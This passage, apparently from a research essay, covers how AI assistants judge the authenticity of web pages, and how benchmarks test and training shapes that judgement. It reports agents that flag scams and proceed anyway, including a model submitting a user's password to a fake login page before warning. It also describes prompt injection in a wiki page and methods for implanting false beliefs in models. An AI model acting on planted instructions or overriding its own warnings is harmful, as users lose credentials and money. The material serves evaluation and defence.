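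The October 2025 version also has an example of a page with the right address but the wrong content. A user asks the model to carry out security changes described on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The model should point out those directions, explain that the page may have been compromised, and ask for confirmation before changing anything. Marlow's assistant did something similar with the paragraph about passwords.

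The Model Spec mentions web pages, but mostly as places where a model might find bad instructions or send private data. It says that "a random web page should not be trusted at all", which in context is sensible advice about how much weight to give instructions that a tool returns. A model that applied this advice to factual claims would reject many real product launches. None of these passages explains how to work out who published a page, or warns against calling a real one fake.

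Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. It asks Claude to express no more and no less confidence than the evidence supports, and to share relevant information by default, even if nobody has asked for it. It also discourages deliberately vague answers, which would count against the "may warrant caution" reply about the fake installation page.

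The constitution treats documents, search results and tool outputs much as the Model Spec does. Claude should treat instructions in them as information, not commands. It should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, though it can be somewhat less wary if the message only asks it to be safer. A fake notice telling Claude to be more careful with passwords would do little harm, but one telling it to collect them could do a lot. Both documents have general principles that apply to doubtful pages but no procedure for establishing who published one.

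The constitution asks Claude to weigh harms that its behaviour could cause to Anthropic, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight and to assess Anthropic's conduct as candidly as anyone else's. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec forbids the company's models to pursue revenue for it as a goal. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the right answer is that the free plan may be enough. The Spec also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its aims. Denying a true report would probably hurt the company more once the user found out, even though someone could read this aim as a reason to play down an embarrassing page.

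Published rules are only evidence of what a developer intends. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and that users can learn how closely the models follow it only by using them.

The rules may also give little help with hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. The older wiki example has the same weakness, because almost anyone would question an order to turn off two-factor authentication and let strangers in. It would be harder to judge a page on an unfamiliar domain that asks staff to install a routine update, which could be either a real notice or an attack.

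### Should the assistant warn early?

One argument for warning users early is that the attacks are fast. The fake Claude Code pages needed the victim to paste only one command, so a careful verdict ten minutes later would have been no use. But an early warning can also hurt a company by calling its real page a scam. An assistant may repeat that mistake to everyone who asks about a launch that day, so it can mislead far more people than a mistaken friend could.

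Much of this disagreement goes away if the assistant separates advice from accusation. "Don't enter your password until you've checked this through Marlow's site" is reasonable advice even if the page is probably authentic, and the assistant can give it at once without accusing anyone. Calling the page a phishing site accuses whoever runs it, so the assistant should wait until it has evidence such as a copied page with an altered command, not just a strange domain.

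Early warnings are still less useful if users see so many that they stop reading them. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI similarly says that agents that ask users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. Nobody has shown how many warnings about web pages it would take to have this effect in a chat, so the risk is a reason to keep warnings short and specific, but a weak reason to withhold one from somebody who is about to type in a password.

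### Should it raise doubts that nobody asked about?

Users who ask for a summary of a page usually don't want a paragraph on domain ownership first. Starting every summary with one would be tiresome and would cast doubt on ordinary pages. But users who have noticed nothing wrong are the most likely to be fooled by an impostor, and they won't ask whether the page is authentic.

An assistant can decide whether to mention its doubts by using a confidence threshold that rises with the harm a mistake would cause. If it is sure enough for what the user is about to do, it can answer without comment. Otherwise, it should mention its doubts whether or not the user asked. For example, if a page has an 89% chance of being authentic, the assistant would simply summarize it for a reader but warn someone who is logging in.

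The assistant has to guess what the user will do next. Someone may ask for a summary of an installation page and run the command a minute later. It therefore makes sense to judge a doubtful page by the riskiest action it offers visitors. If the page has a login form, a payment form or a command to paste, the assistant should include a sentence of warning, even in a summary. Careful attribution is enough if the page contains only text. For example, "A page at marlow-news.example reports that the free plan is ending" identifies the source of the claim without interrupting the user.

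Companies that build products on a model may prefer that the assistant not mention its doubts about a page, because warnings can annoy customers or draw attention to a partner's odd domain. The assistant can reasonably leave out a remark about who published a page for those reasons, but it should still warn a customer who may be about to give a password to a thief.

### Should it give a verdict or only the evidence?

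The case for giving only the evidence is that models make mistakes and the user has to live with the result. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position on a related question as warning people about a mistake but letting them make it. The new Spec says that a model can raise things the user may have overlooked, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

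That principle, however, concerns what people choose to do. Who published a page is a question of fact, so stating the answer doesn't take a choice away from anybody. A bare list of findings can mislead, since people who knew how to interpret it probably wouldn't have needed to ask. For example, many people who are told that a domain has a hidden registrant and a valid certificate would wrongly take the first as a sign of guilt and the second as proof of safety.

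A verdict with the one or two reasons that decided it is more useful to most users than a list of everything the assistant found. If the assistant says it relied on a link from Marlow's home page, for example, a user who knows that Marlow's site was hacked last night can correct the assistant. Journalists and security staff may want the full list, which the assistant can provide if they ask.

When the evidence is balanced, the assistant should say that it can't tell whether the page is authentic and explain what would settle the question, such as a reply from the company's support team. The user still decides what to do next. If they have read the warning and want to open the page anyway, the assistant can suggest ways to limit the damage, such as not reusing a password.

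## How can this behaviour be tested?

An assistant that gives good advice about a doubtful page may still type a password into it when working as an agent, which uses a browser and other tools to carry out tasks. A test therefore has to record what the assistant does as well as what it says. Companies and academic researchers have built several such tests, mostly to measure how often agents fall for fraud. They reveal less about false alarms, and none compares pages about events before and after a model's knowledge cutoff.

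### 1Password's SCAM benchmark

In February 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a benchmark called SCAM (Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure). *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 scenarios of ordinary office work, such as catching up on email before a meeting. Each scenario contained a trap, for instance a phishing link in a normal-looking message, and nobody pointed it out to the model. The model had a simulated inbox, browser and password vault, and a simulated user gave it tasks over several turns.

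A model scored highest if it warned the user and refused to go on, lower if it warned the user but went on, and lowest if it went on without detecting anything wrong. 1Password also counted critical failures, meaning actions that would leak passwords, lose money or compromise a system in real life. It ran each of eight models through every scenario three times with no special instructions and three times with 1,200 words of general security advice.

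| Model | Average score without the text | Average score with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.5% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 94.8% |

Every model had critical failures in every run without the text, and the total across all models and runs fell from 287 to 10 with it. The text doesn't mention any of the scenarios. One of its rules is to read a domain from right to left before opening the link.

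In one scenario, the user asked the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, for a document that a colleague had shared. The model opened the link, took the user's password from the vault and submitted it on a fake Microsoft 365 login page at acmecorp-sharepoint[.]com-docs[.]cloud. It warned the user only afterwards, writing "Hold on, I want to flag something" and correctly explaining that the registrable domain was com-docs[.]cloud. A late warning helps somewhat, because the user can change the password at once, but the attacker already has it. With the security text, the same model flagged the link while summarizing the inbox and didn't open it. The average score on this scenario rose from 13% to 100%.

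Meller describes no harmless controls, such as a real shared document on an unfamiliar domain, and gives no false-alarm rate. A model that refused to open any link would also have avoided this trap. The results therefore show that the text made the models much safer in these scenarios, but not whether it also made them reject authentic pages.

The total score also covers scenarios with no impostor page or other impersonation. In one of these, the only scenario that every model failed at first, the user asked the model to forward a colleague's meeting notes, which had passwords in them.

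1Password has a commercial interest in showing that agents mishandle passwords, and it calls the results preliminary. But it released the scenarios and the scoring system, so others can check them. It also has a page that replays the Opus 4.6 run.

### Agents that notice and go ahead anyway

Newer models still have this problem. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in November on working copies of 363 reported scam sites and 53 legitimate ones, where an agent could "pay" without any money moving. Depending on the model, agents completed the fraudulent transaction in 11% to 35% of attempts.

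The researchers then asked the same models directly whether each site was legitimate or a scam. The models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had fooled them earlier. A direct question prompts a model to look for fraud, so these results don't prove that the agents had recognized the scams while working. But in 45% of the cases where an agent was fooled, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent, for example, questioned a deposit to a private individual and then paid it. Agents that mentioned a risk mostly justified going ahead by pointing to the user's request.

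Agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Many of the payment scams were dishonest shops or investment sites operating under their own names. Those pages are fraudulent but authentic, because they come from the business they claim to come from. When the main warning sign was a false claim to be a known brand or authority, the models went ahead in 10% to 23% of attempts.

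Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, found an even wider gap between recognizing a suspicious site and stopping. They ran about 7,500 sessions with four models, mostly on 91 scam sites they had built. In one condition, they told the agents to stop and consider whether the site was safe before submitting anything. Even then, agents that had called a site suspicious submitted critical data, such as a card or social security number, in 35.9% of sessions. A test that counted only warnings would have scored those sessions as successes.

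Agents also seldom look for evidence elsewhere. Wu and colleagues gave two models access to a search engine and a few services for checking websites, and neither used any of them in 100 attempts. That would be a serious weakness in judging authenticity, which often depends on finding a link from the company's own site.

A short reminder helped much more than access to other sites. When the user's request included one sentence saying that some websites may be scams, three models went ahead with fraudulent transactions 24 percentage points less often. Together, the models completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 154 of 159 compared with all 159 without the reminder.

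### What harmless controls reveal

Ahmed and colleagues' test of agents that log in to websites, which showed the value of supplying a company's official domain, paired each phishing case with a legitimate one. Both cases in a pair involved the same company and the same request, and differed only in the address or the security of the connection. When a user asked an agent to log in at a given address, the seven models sent data to the wrong place in 19.9% to 76.7% of phishing cases and did not complete 0.1% to 13.7% of the legitimate logins.

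The results were very different when Ahmed and colleagues asked the agents to sort an inbox without mentioning logins. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but it left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. Without the legitimate twins, the test would have shown only the 1.8% leak rate, which looks close to perfect.

Another part of the test measured whether an agent could ignore a phishing link and log in through a trusted address instead. The best model managed this in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in this part but never reached the real login page. Some of that restraint may be sensible, since an agent that hands the decision back to the user hasn't necessarily misjudged the page.

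These figures are hard to read as judgments about authenticity. All the companies were invented, and in half of the login tests nobody told the agent which domain was real, so it couldn't know whether a bank called Kestrel Credit used kestrel-credit.example or kestrel-credit.invalid. Asking the user would have been a good response, but on the legitimate page it counted as a refusal.

Second, the researchers counted a company's real domain as a phishing case if the connection was unencrypted. Opus 4.8 submitted data in 90.6% of those cases, compared with 9.4% of cases with a misspelled domain. Sending a password over an unencrypted connection is a security mistake, but a different one from trusting an impostor. The overall leak rate therefore overstates how often the models trusted impostors.

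Harmless control sites are useful only if the tester reports whether agents finished the tasks on them. Roy and colleagues included ten harmless sites that asked for the same personal data for legitimate reasons, and reported that the agents "leaked nothing" there. An agent that filled in the forms safely and one that refused to fill them in would both get that result, so it can't be used as a false-alarm rate.

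### Which pages to include

A test of how well assistants judge authenticity needs both authentic and impostor pages for every situation where assistants are likely to make one kind of mistake. The main set could cover every combination of three factors: whether the page is authentic, whether its subject dates from before or after the model's cutoff, and whether the model knows the domain.

| Page | Familiar domain | Unfamiliar domain |
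|---|---|---|
| Authentic, before the cutoff | An old price list on the company's main site | A product site that the company has run for years |
| Authentic, after the cutoff | A launch announcement on the main site | A campaign site for the new product |
| Impostor, before the cutoff | A fake outage notice that an outsider published on the company's domain | A copy of the login page on a lookalike domain |
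| Impostor, after the cutoff | A shared chat that poses as a launch announcement | A fake download page for the new product |

Comparing the two rows of authentic pages would show how much the cutoff adds to false alarms, if the pages are otherwise similar. Testers should pair an announcement from before the cutoff with a later one of the same length, from the same company and domain. If the assistant rejects many more of the later announcements, the cutoff is probably the reason.

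The test set needs as many impostor pages from after the assistant's training cutoff as from before it. Otherwise, an assistant could do well by believing every page about something new. An especially useful pair would be a real launch page and a page with the same layout for a product that doesn't exist. The assistant couldn't tell them apart from memory, so it would have to check.

Training cutoffs differ between models, so the testers have to sort the pages again for each one. They should also leave out events from the last few months before the cutoff, because the model's training data may not cover them.

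Three further groups of pages would test whether the assistant can avoid a simple choice between real and fake:

- **Outsiders' content on real domains.** Some of these pages should be harmless, such as a customer's forum post or a shared chat about cooking. An assistant that learned to distrust every shared chat would fail on them.
- **Parody, fan sites and honest resellers.** The right answer is that the page doesn't come from the company but doesn't pretend to either, so the scoring has to allow for this answer.
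- **Pages the assistant can't judge.** Examples are pasted text with no address, or an unfamiliar domain with a hidden registrant and no link from the company.

For the third group, the testers need to be sure that "I can't tell" is the best answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer from a given passage and altered each passage until it no longer supported an answer. It also made smaller changes that left the question answerable. A tester could do the same with evidence about a page. If a link from the company's site is the deciding evidence, removing it should change the right answer to "I can't tell", while removing the certificate details should change nothing.

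Both versions are necessary. GPT-4o, one of the older models in that study, answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but declined over 60% of those it could have answered.

The correct answer depends on what evidence the assistant has and whether it can access the web. Testers should present each page with several kinds of request, such as "Is this real?", "Summarize this" and "Log in for me", because a model that recognizes a fake page when asked about it may miss it during a task.

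### Establishing the correct answers

Testers need to find out who published each page without using the assistant's own tools. Otherwise, they may overrate those tools, as Mashood and Nabeel probably did with their lookup tool.

The organization itself is the best source for authentic pages, ideally the team that manages its domains, because customer support staff may never have heard of a campaign site that another department launched. For impostor pages, testers can build their own copies, as 1Password did, or use pages that human investigators have examined. *PhishLumos* (2025), a study of phishing campaigns, took its phishing addresses from Japan's national computer emergency team, JPCERT/CC, whose analysts check each reported address by hand. Such lists contain few fake press releases or policy statements, so testers would have to write some.

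Another language model is a poor substitute for these sources. If its training ended before a launch, it could judge the real announcement fake and mark the assistant's correct answer wrong. Models also tend to be lenient towards their own work. When Muhamed and colleagues had models check test questions that models had written, the models passed an average of 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of those written by other models.

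Human reviewers will disagree about whether some pages are authentic. In a benchmark of software flaws, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, moved disputed items out of the scored set instead of changing their labels. A mistaken objection could then remove a good item but never add a wrong label. The same rule would suit web pages, but it would tend to remove the hardest ones, so the testers should publish how many pages they removed and of what kinds.

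### Freezing pages that change

A test on live websites would soon stop working, because companies edit their pages and phishing sites may last only days. Testers should therefore use saved copies of pages. They should capture these with an ordinary browser and check by eye that each copy is complete, because automated captures can fail. *TraceScope* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which security analysts submitted suspicious addresses from their daily work. Of the 71 that the researchers could use, 18 returned errors or timed out when opened in a standard automated browser.

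Archives can't supply everything a test needs. Wu and colleagues started from about 88,000 reported scam addresses and recovered only 9,152 complete pages. They rebuilt missing checkout pages, and for about half of the sites in their final set, they also had to add the fraudulent claim or condition themselves, based on how such scams work.

Testers need to freeze a page and the evidence around it on the same day. That evidence includes the domain's registration record and certificate, the search results, and the pages on the company's site that might link to the page. If an assistant could search today's web for a phishing domain from last spring, it would find security reports naming the domain and get the answer right without having to judge the page. A user who saw the page on its first day wouldn't have had those reports.

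The system prompt should also give the date when the testers captured the material, even if they run the test later. If they captured everything in June but the prompt gives a date in December, a page that announces a launch "today" looks suspicious for no good reason.

A test's set-up can reveal which pages are fake. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026), a study of a threat-detecting browser extension, recommends test pages that don't describe themselves and that have distinct host names, with a legitimate login page as a control. 1Password's replay page labels the shared-document scenario "phish-shared-doc", which is harmless there but would ruin the test if it appeared in an address. In ScamWorld, some fake reassurances, such as invented seals, appeared only on the scam sites, so a model could have done well by treating every seal as a sign of a scam.

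Reserved names such as marlowlabs.example are safe but look artificial. On a closed network, testers can use realistic names without risking contact with a real site. Models may still suspect a test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated about being in one in 70% of its ScamWorld attempts. When Wu and colleagues excluded every attempt in which a model mentioned an evaluation, no rate changed by more than eight percentage points. They conclude that this suspicion doesn't explain their main results, but eight points would be a large change for a model with an 18% failure rate.

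A published test also becomes less useful over time. Its pages can enter the training data of later models, which may then reproduce memorized answers, and events from after one model's training cutoff will fall before a later model's cutoff. Testers can keep part of the test private and add new pages for each generation of models.

### What to measure

Testers should report the **false-clearance rate** (the share of impostor pages the assistant judged authentic) and the **false-alarm rate** (the share of authentic pages it judged to be impostors). They should also report how often it answered "I can't tell" when the evidence was sufficient, because an assistant that always gave that answer would be useless but have a rate of zero for both mistakes.

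Scorers should count it as a false alarm when the assistant calls an authentic page a phishing site, but not when it advises the user to log in through the main site. The definition of detection can also change the results. Wu and colleagues found detection rates between 65% and 81% when they counted any warning that a site seemed suspicious, and between 58% and 80% when they required the agent to name a specific sign of fraud.

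#### Calibration

An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the pages it calls 90% likely to be authentic should be authentic.

The Brier score measures the quality of such probabilities. For each page, let *p* be the probability the assistant gives that the page is authentic, and let *y* be 1 if it is authentic and 0 if it is an impostor. The score is the average of the squared differences over all N pages:

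Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Scores range from 0 for a perfect assistant to 1 for one that is always certain and always wrong, so lower is better. Suppose an assistant gives each of ten pages a 90% chance of being authentic, and seven of them are. The seven authentic pages contribute 0.01 each and the three fakes 0.81 each, so the score is 2.5 divided by 10, or 0.25. If the assistant had given each page a 70% chance, the score would have been 0.21.

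Exaggerating doesn't pay under this score. If the true chance that a page is authentic is *q*, the expected score for an answer of *p* is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The assistant can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so its best strategy is to give its honest probability. This also works for pages it can't judge, because the testers still know who published them.

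A Brier score means little without a comparison. If 98% of the pages in a test set are authentic, an assistant that answered "98%" every time without looking would score 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Testers should report how much better the assistant does than this constant answer.

Muhamed and colleagues used another measure, expected calibration error. It groups answers by stated confidence, then averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. They found severe overconfidence. More than 73% of the models' answers had the highest possible confidence, although only 40% to 69% were right. Those models are from 2025 or earlier, and the questions weren't about web pages. The measure also doesn't test whether an assistant can tell authentic pages from fake ones. An assistant that answered "50%" for every page in a test with equal numbers of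 each would have no calibration error, but its Brier score would be a poor 0.25.

#### Tool use and the order of actions

Test logs show which pages the assistant opened and which records it looked up. Testers can use them to count how often it made the check that would have settled whether the page was authentic, and how often it looked up records when the address was enough. They can also compare the logs with the assistant's answers to find cases where it claimed to have checked something it never opened.

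A correct verdict may rest on weak evidence. In ScamWorld, agents stopped and warned the user 1,700 times, but in 817 of those cases the decisive sign of fraud hadn't yet appeared on the screen. Some of these agents may have noticed another good clue, while others may have been too quick to suspect fraud. Testing agents on authentic pages with the same superficial features would help to distinguish these explanations.

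**Action before checking** is the share of tasks in which the assistant does something risky before making the check that could have prevented it. Risky actions include submitting a password, paying, running a command and opening a link that contains personal data. This has to be measured from the log, because the final message may sound equally careful whether the action or the check came first. Claude Opus 4.6's explanation of the fake SharePoint address, for example, was very good but came one step too late.

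Testers should decide in advance which results would count as failure. Roy and colleagues claimed that instructions alone aren't enough, and before running any sessions they wrote down that they would drop this claim if any set of instructions cut leaks by at least 30 percentage points. The largest cut was 23.3 points, and because they had already set the threshold, they couldn't adjust it to suit the outcome.

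### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 2% of the pages people ask about are impostors, and a checker catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of authentic pages. Out of 100,000 pages, it correctly flags 1,900 of the 2,000 impostors and wrongly flags 980 of the 98,000 authentic pages. About 34% of its 2,880 warnings are therefore false alarms.

The same checker judges 98.9% of all pages correctly, compared with 98% for one that never warns anyone.

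The share of correct warnings falls as impostors become rarer:

| Share of pages that are impostors | Correct warnings per 100,000 pages | False alarms per 100,000 pages | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |
| 0.5% | 475 | 995 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

When impostors are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few impostors. If 2% of pages are impostors and a checker wrongly flags 1% of authentic pages, only 67% of its warnings would be right even if it caught every impostor. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that share to about 79%.

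The real share of impostors among the pages assistants encounter is unknown. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting the share of warnings that are correct over a plausible range of impostor rates, and separately for different requested actions if the risk differs between them. For example, impostors are probably not equally common among login pages and announcements. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a large collection of phishing and legitimate pages, includes test sets in which between 0.05% and 5% of pages are phishing. All four detectors in that study did worse as phishing became rarer.

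The test can contain equal numbers of authentic pages and impostors, even if the real mix is different, because testers can then calculate the share of correct warnings for any mix, as in the table. But they need enough authentic pages to measure a low false-alarm rate. When Wu and colleagues asked directly whether sites were scams, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 raised no false alarms on the 53 legitimate sites. With so few sites, a true rate as high as 5.5% would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 authentic pages with no false alarms. If the assistant may reject recent news, testers would need about 300 authentic pages that date from after the cutoff.

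## How can this behaviour be trained?

Developers can change how an assistant judges pages without retraining it, by adding instructions or recent facts to its prompt. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on example answers that show the desired behaviour. A third method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a training program strengthens the behaviour that earned higher scores. Researchers have tested only some of these methods on impostor pages, so much of the evidence for the others comes from related tasks.

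| Method | Tried on impostor pages | Inferred from related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at run time | Agents that handle email, logins and payments | Rating how believable news claims are |
| Notices of recent facts | No known test | Getting models to act on false facts in a prompt |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | No known test with a chat assistant | Resisting instructions planted in web pages |
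| Reinforcement learning | Agents that meet an imitation of an official page | Resisting planted instructions, avoiding deceptive buttons, stating confidence honestly |

### Instructions at run time

Instructions are the easiest method to try, and 1Password's page of security advice nearly eliminated critical failures in its SCAM test. It is less clear which part of an instruction helps. Ahmed and colleagues compared generic safety advice with an explicit instruction to verify the domain, but they supplied a list of trusted domains only with the explicit instruction, so the list may have helped more than the wording.

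A simple rule can also help an attacker who knows it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a study of AI agents that screen email, includes 73 phishing messages whose sender address and link share one domain, because the attacker registered it for both. These messages would pass if an assistant were told to check that the two domains match.

Instructions can also make a model doubt true news. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this when Guo and colleagues briefed it on persuasion techniques. The briefing describes 13 groups of techniques, how common each is, and which tend to occur together. It is based on their analysis of 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims.

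GPT-4o-mini used the study's 7-point scale to rate 240 false claims and 40 true ones about events after its cutoff. The researchers measured the gap between its average ratings for true and false claims.

| Text added to the prompt | Gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| A request to consider whether the claim is accurate | 0.77 |
| A reminder that a persuasion technique doesn't make a claim false | 1.00 |
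| The briefing on techniques | 1.61 |
| The briefing and the reminder | 2.06 |

With both the briefing and the reminder, the average rating rose from 4.03 to 4.69 for true claims and fell from 3.25 to 2.63 for false ones. The briefing raised the chance that a true claim outranked a false one from 68% to about 82%, with or without the reminder, so the reminder seems to have spread this model's ratings further apart without improving its ranking of the claims. The reminder mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose gap between the average ratings of true and false claims was 0.88 with no briefing, 0.44 with the briefing alone and 1.96 with both.

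People benefited much less. In an experiment with 749 US adults, the two texts together widened the gap by 0.23 points overall, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics. Average belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, so the briefing didn't make people more cynical.

GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources, so the models may have partly responded to differences in style. The models also saw only the claims, without a web address or any other sign of where they came from. Knowing the techniques would not help an assistant distinguish OpenAI's download page from an exact copy, because both would use the same techniques. The reminder probably transfers better to web pages, since an urgent warning or a boastful launch announcement can come from the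 real company.

### Notices of recent facts

Anthropic's system prompt notice about the suspension of Fable 5 gives the model information it could not have learned in training. Two studies suggest how well models absorb such information, although both used false claims because the researchers wanted to control what a model believes during safety research.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 24 false facts, ranging from invented news to an inverse cube law of gravity. For each fact, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. They compared this with fine-tuning the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true.

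The prompts worked well in ordinary use. The model applied the facts when it wrote code or made estimates that depended on them indirectly. But it often abandoned them when another model argued against them over four turns, or when instructed to rely on common sense. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their false beliefs, except for the most absurd ones, and reasoning for longer made almost no difference.

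A user who insists that a true notice is wrong might therefore persuade an assistant to disbelieve it. Such persuasion is probably less likely to work than in this experiment, where the arguments supported the truth and often matched what the model already knew.

The invented news shows why models have difficulty with surprising events. The researchers started from real events after the model's cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which those events hadn't happened. Even before prompting or fine-tuning, the model's answers to indirect questions often fitted the false version, because the real event was less likely. Fine-tuning on documents could correct this for a particular event, but it would work just as well for a hoax, because it doesn't teach the model to distinguish true news from false.

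Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid retraining a model for every new fact. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about many false facts, with each fact stated in a labelled "facts" field before its document. They then put new false facts in the field and measured the share of answers that acted on a fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this share rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

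When a model reports news from a notice, it is better to mention the source, as in "According to a notice from my developer, access was suspended on 12 June", than to present the fact as a memory. The original model almost always mentioned the source when it went along with a fact in the field. The trained models fell short of models fine-tuned on a single fact when the fact was an event after the cutoff, because they kept attributing the news to the prompt. A model can evidently use a notice without treating it as part of its own knowledge.

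Training a model to believe the field also made it more gullible. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the models' internal calculations. When the field contained a false fact, this signal was clear in the original model and nearly absent in the trained one. The signal was also weaker in the trained model when the false statement was elsewhere in the system prompt, so some of the added trust had spread to text outside the field. Sutradhar and Roger describe the method as a research tool, not for use in deployed models.

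### Fine-tuning on example answers

Example answers are a good way to teach an assistant how to report its findings. A developer could write conversations in which the assistant says it can't open pages, or advises a user to log in another way without accusing anyone. Each example would need to include the tool results behind the answer, because if an example called a page authentic with no visible check, the model might learn to sound certain without checking.

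Training data, like a test, would benefit from including the same page several times with different evidence, so that the page's appearance would not predict the right answer.

These recommendations are inferences. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers have bypassed models fine-tuned on a fixed set of planted instructions by adapting their attacks to those models. Phishers could adapt in the same way if models were trained on a fixed set of past lookalike pages.

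Fine-tuning can also teach a model to state probabilities. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), when trainers know the correct answer, training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning, with less random variation. Direct training would suit a model that judges a fixed set of evidence. Reinforcement learning has an advantage when the model must decide which evidence to collect, because each choice determines what it sees next.

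### One training episode

In a proposed training episode, Marlow Labs has launched Heron on a new domain, heron-app.example, and the trainers have a saved copy of the launch page.

1. **Page.** The simulation loads the page along with search results, a registration record and a copy of Marlow's home page from the same day. The system prompt gives that date. The model can't see the label "authentic".
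2. **Request.** A simulated user writes, "Sign me up for the free trial."
3. **Tools.** The model can open pages, search, and look up registration records, which greatly improved ownership judgements in Mashood and Nabeel's tests. It finds that the domain is nine days old, then opens Marlow's home page and sees a link to the new site.
4. **Answer.** The model signs the user up and mentions the link. In a field that the user wouldn't see, it records the verdict "authentic" and a probability of 97%.
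5. **Reward.** A program compares the verdict and probability with the label. It also searches the log for risky actions taken before a check, and for checks that the model claimed but never made.
6. **Update.** The training program runs the episode several times and strengthens the choices made in the runs with above-average rewards.

Other episodes would use an impostor page with the same layout and no link from Marlow's site. In some, the model would have no tools, and "I can't tell" would be the best verdict.

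If every run of an episode earns the same reward, training has no basis for favouring one run over another. Hashmi and colleagues dealt with this by training a second model to write tasks of suitable difficulty. If the agent succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts at a task, the second model receives a reward of 1 − 2|s − ½|, before a deduction for repetitive tasks. This reward is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Trainers could use the same rule to choose web pages.

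The closest published precedent is *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which replaces an official page with a local imitation. The agent fails if it clicks or types in the imitation, and the safe route is to enter the official address in the address bar. This is a good habit, but the agent could do it on every page without judging who published the page. It also wouldn't learn what to do when the authentic page is on a ticketing firm's domain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Phishing Detection with Transformer-Based Semantic Features* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to phishing more directly, but it trains a classifier, which doesn't have to advise a user.

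### A reward for both kinds of error

Suppose a model earned one point for each impostor page it flagged and nothing for anything else. It would get the highest possible score by calling every page an impostor. Checking pages could only lower its score, because it might clear an impostor by mistake.

A small penalty for false alarms would not solve this. Let *p* be the probability that a page is authentic and *a* the penalty for a false alarm. Flagging the page increases the model's expected reward whenever (1 − p) > a × p, which simplifies to p < 1/(1 + a). With a penalty of 0.1, the model would maximize its expected reward by flagging every page with less than a 91% chance of being authentic.

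A better reward has one part for the stated probability and another for the verdict:

R = −(p − y)² − V

Here *p* is the probability the model outputs, and *y* is 1 for an authentic page and 0 for an impostor. The first part is the negative Brier score, so the model does best by reporting its actual estimate. V is the penalty for the verdict, which in this example is 5 for a false clearance, 2 for a false alarm, 0.2 for "I can't tell" and 0 for a correct verdict.

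If p is the model's probability that the page is authentic, the expected penalty is 5(1 − p) for the verdict "authentic", 2p for "impostor" and 0.2 for "I can't tell". The model therefore does best to say "authentic" when p is above 96%, "impostor" when p is below 10% and "I can't tell" in between. Trainers could lower the penalty for wrongly calling a page authentic when the user only wants to read it.

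The next table compares four ways of answering on 100 pages, half of them impostors. The model that checks is certain and correct about 90 pages. For the other ten, five authentic and five impostors, it outputs "I can't tell" and a probability of 50%.

| Way of answering | Points for catching impostors only | Total of R |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every page an impostor, with certainty | 50 | −150 |
| Calls every page authentic, with certainty | 0 | −300 |
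| Always says "I can't tell", at 50% | 0 | −45 |
| Checks each page | 45 | −4.5 |

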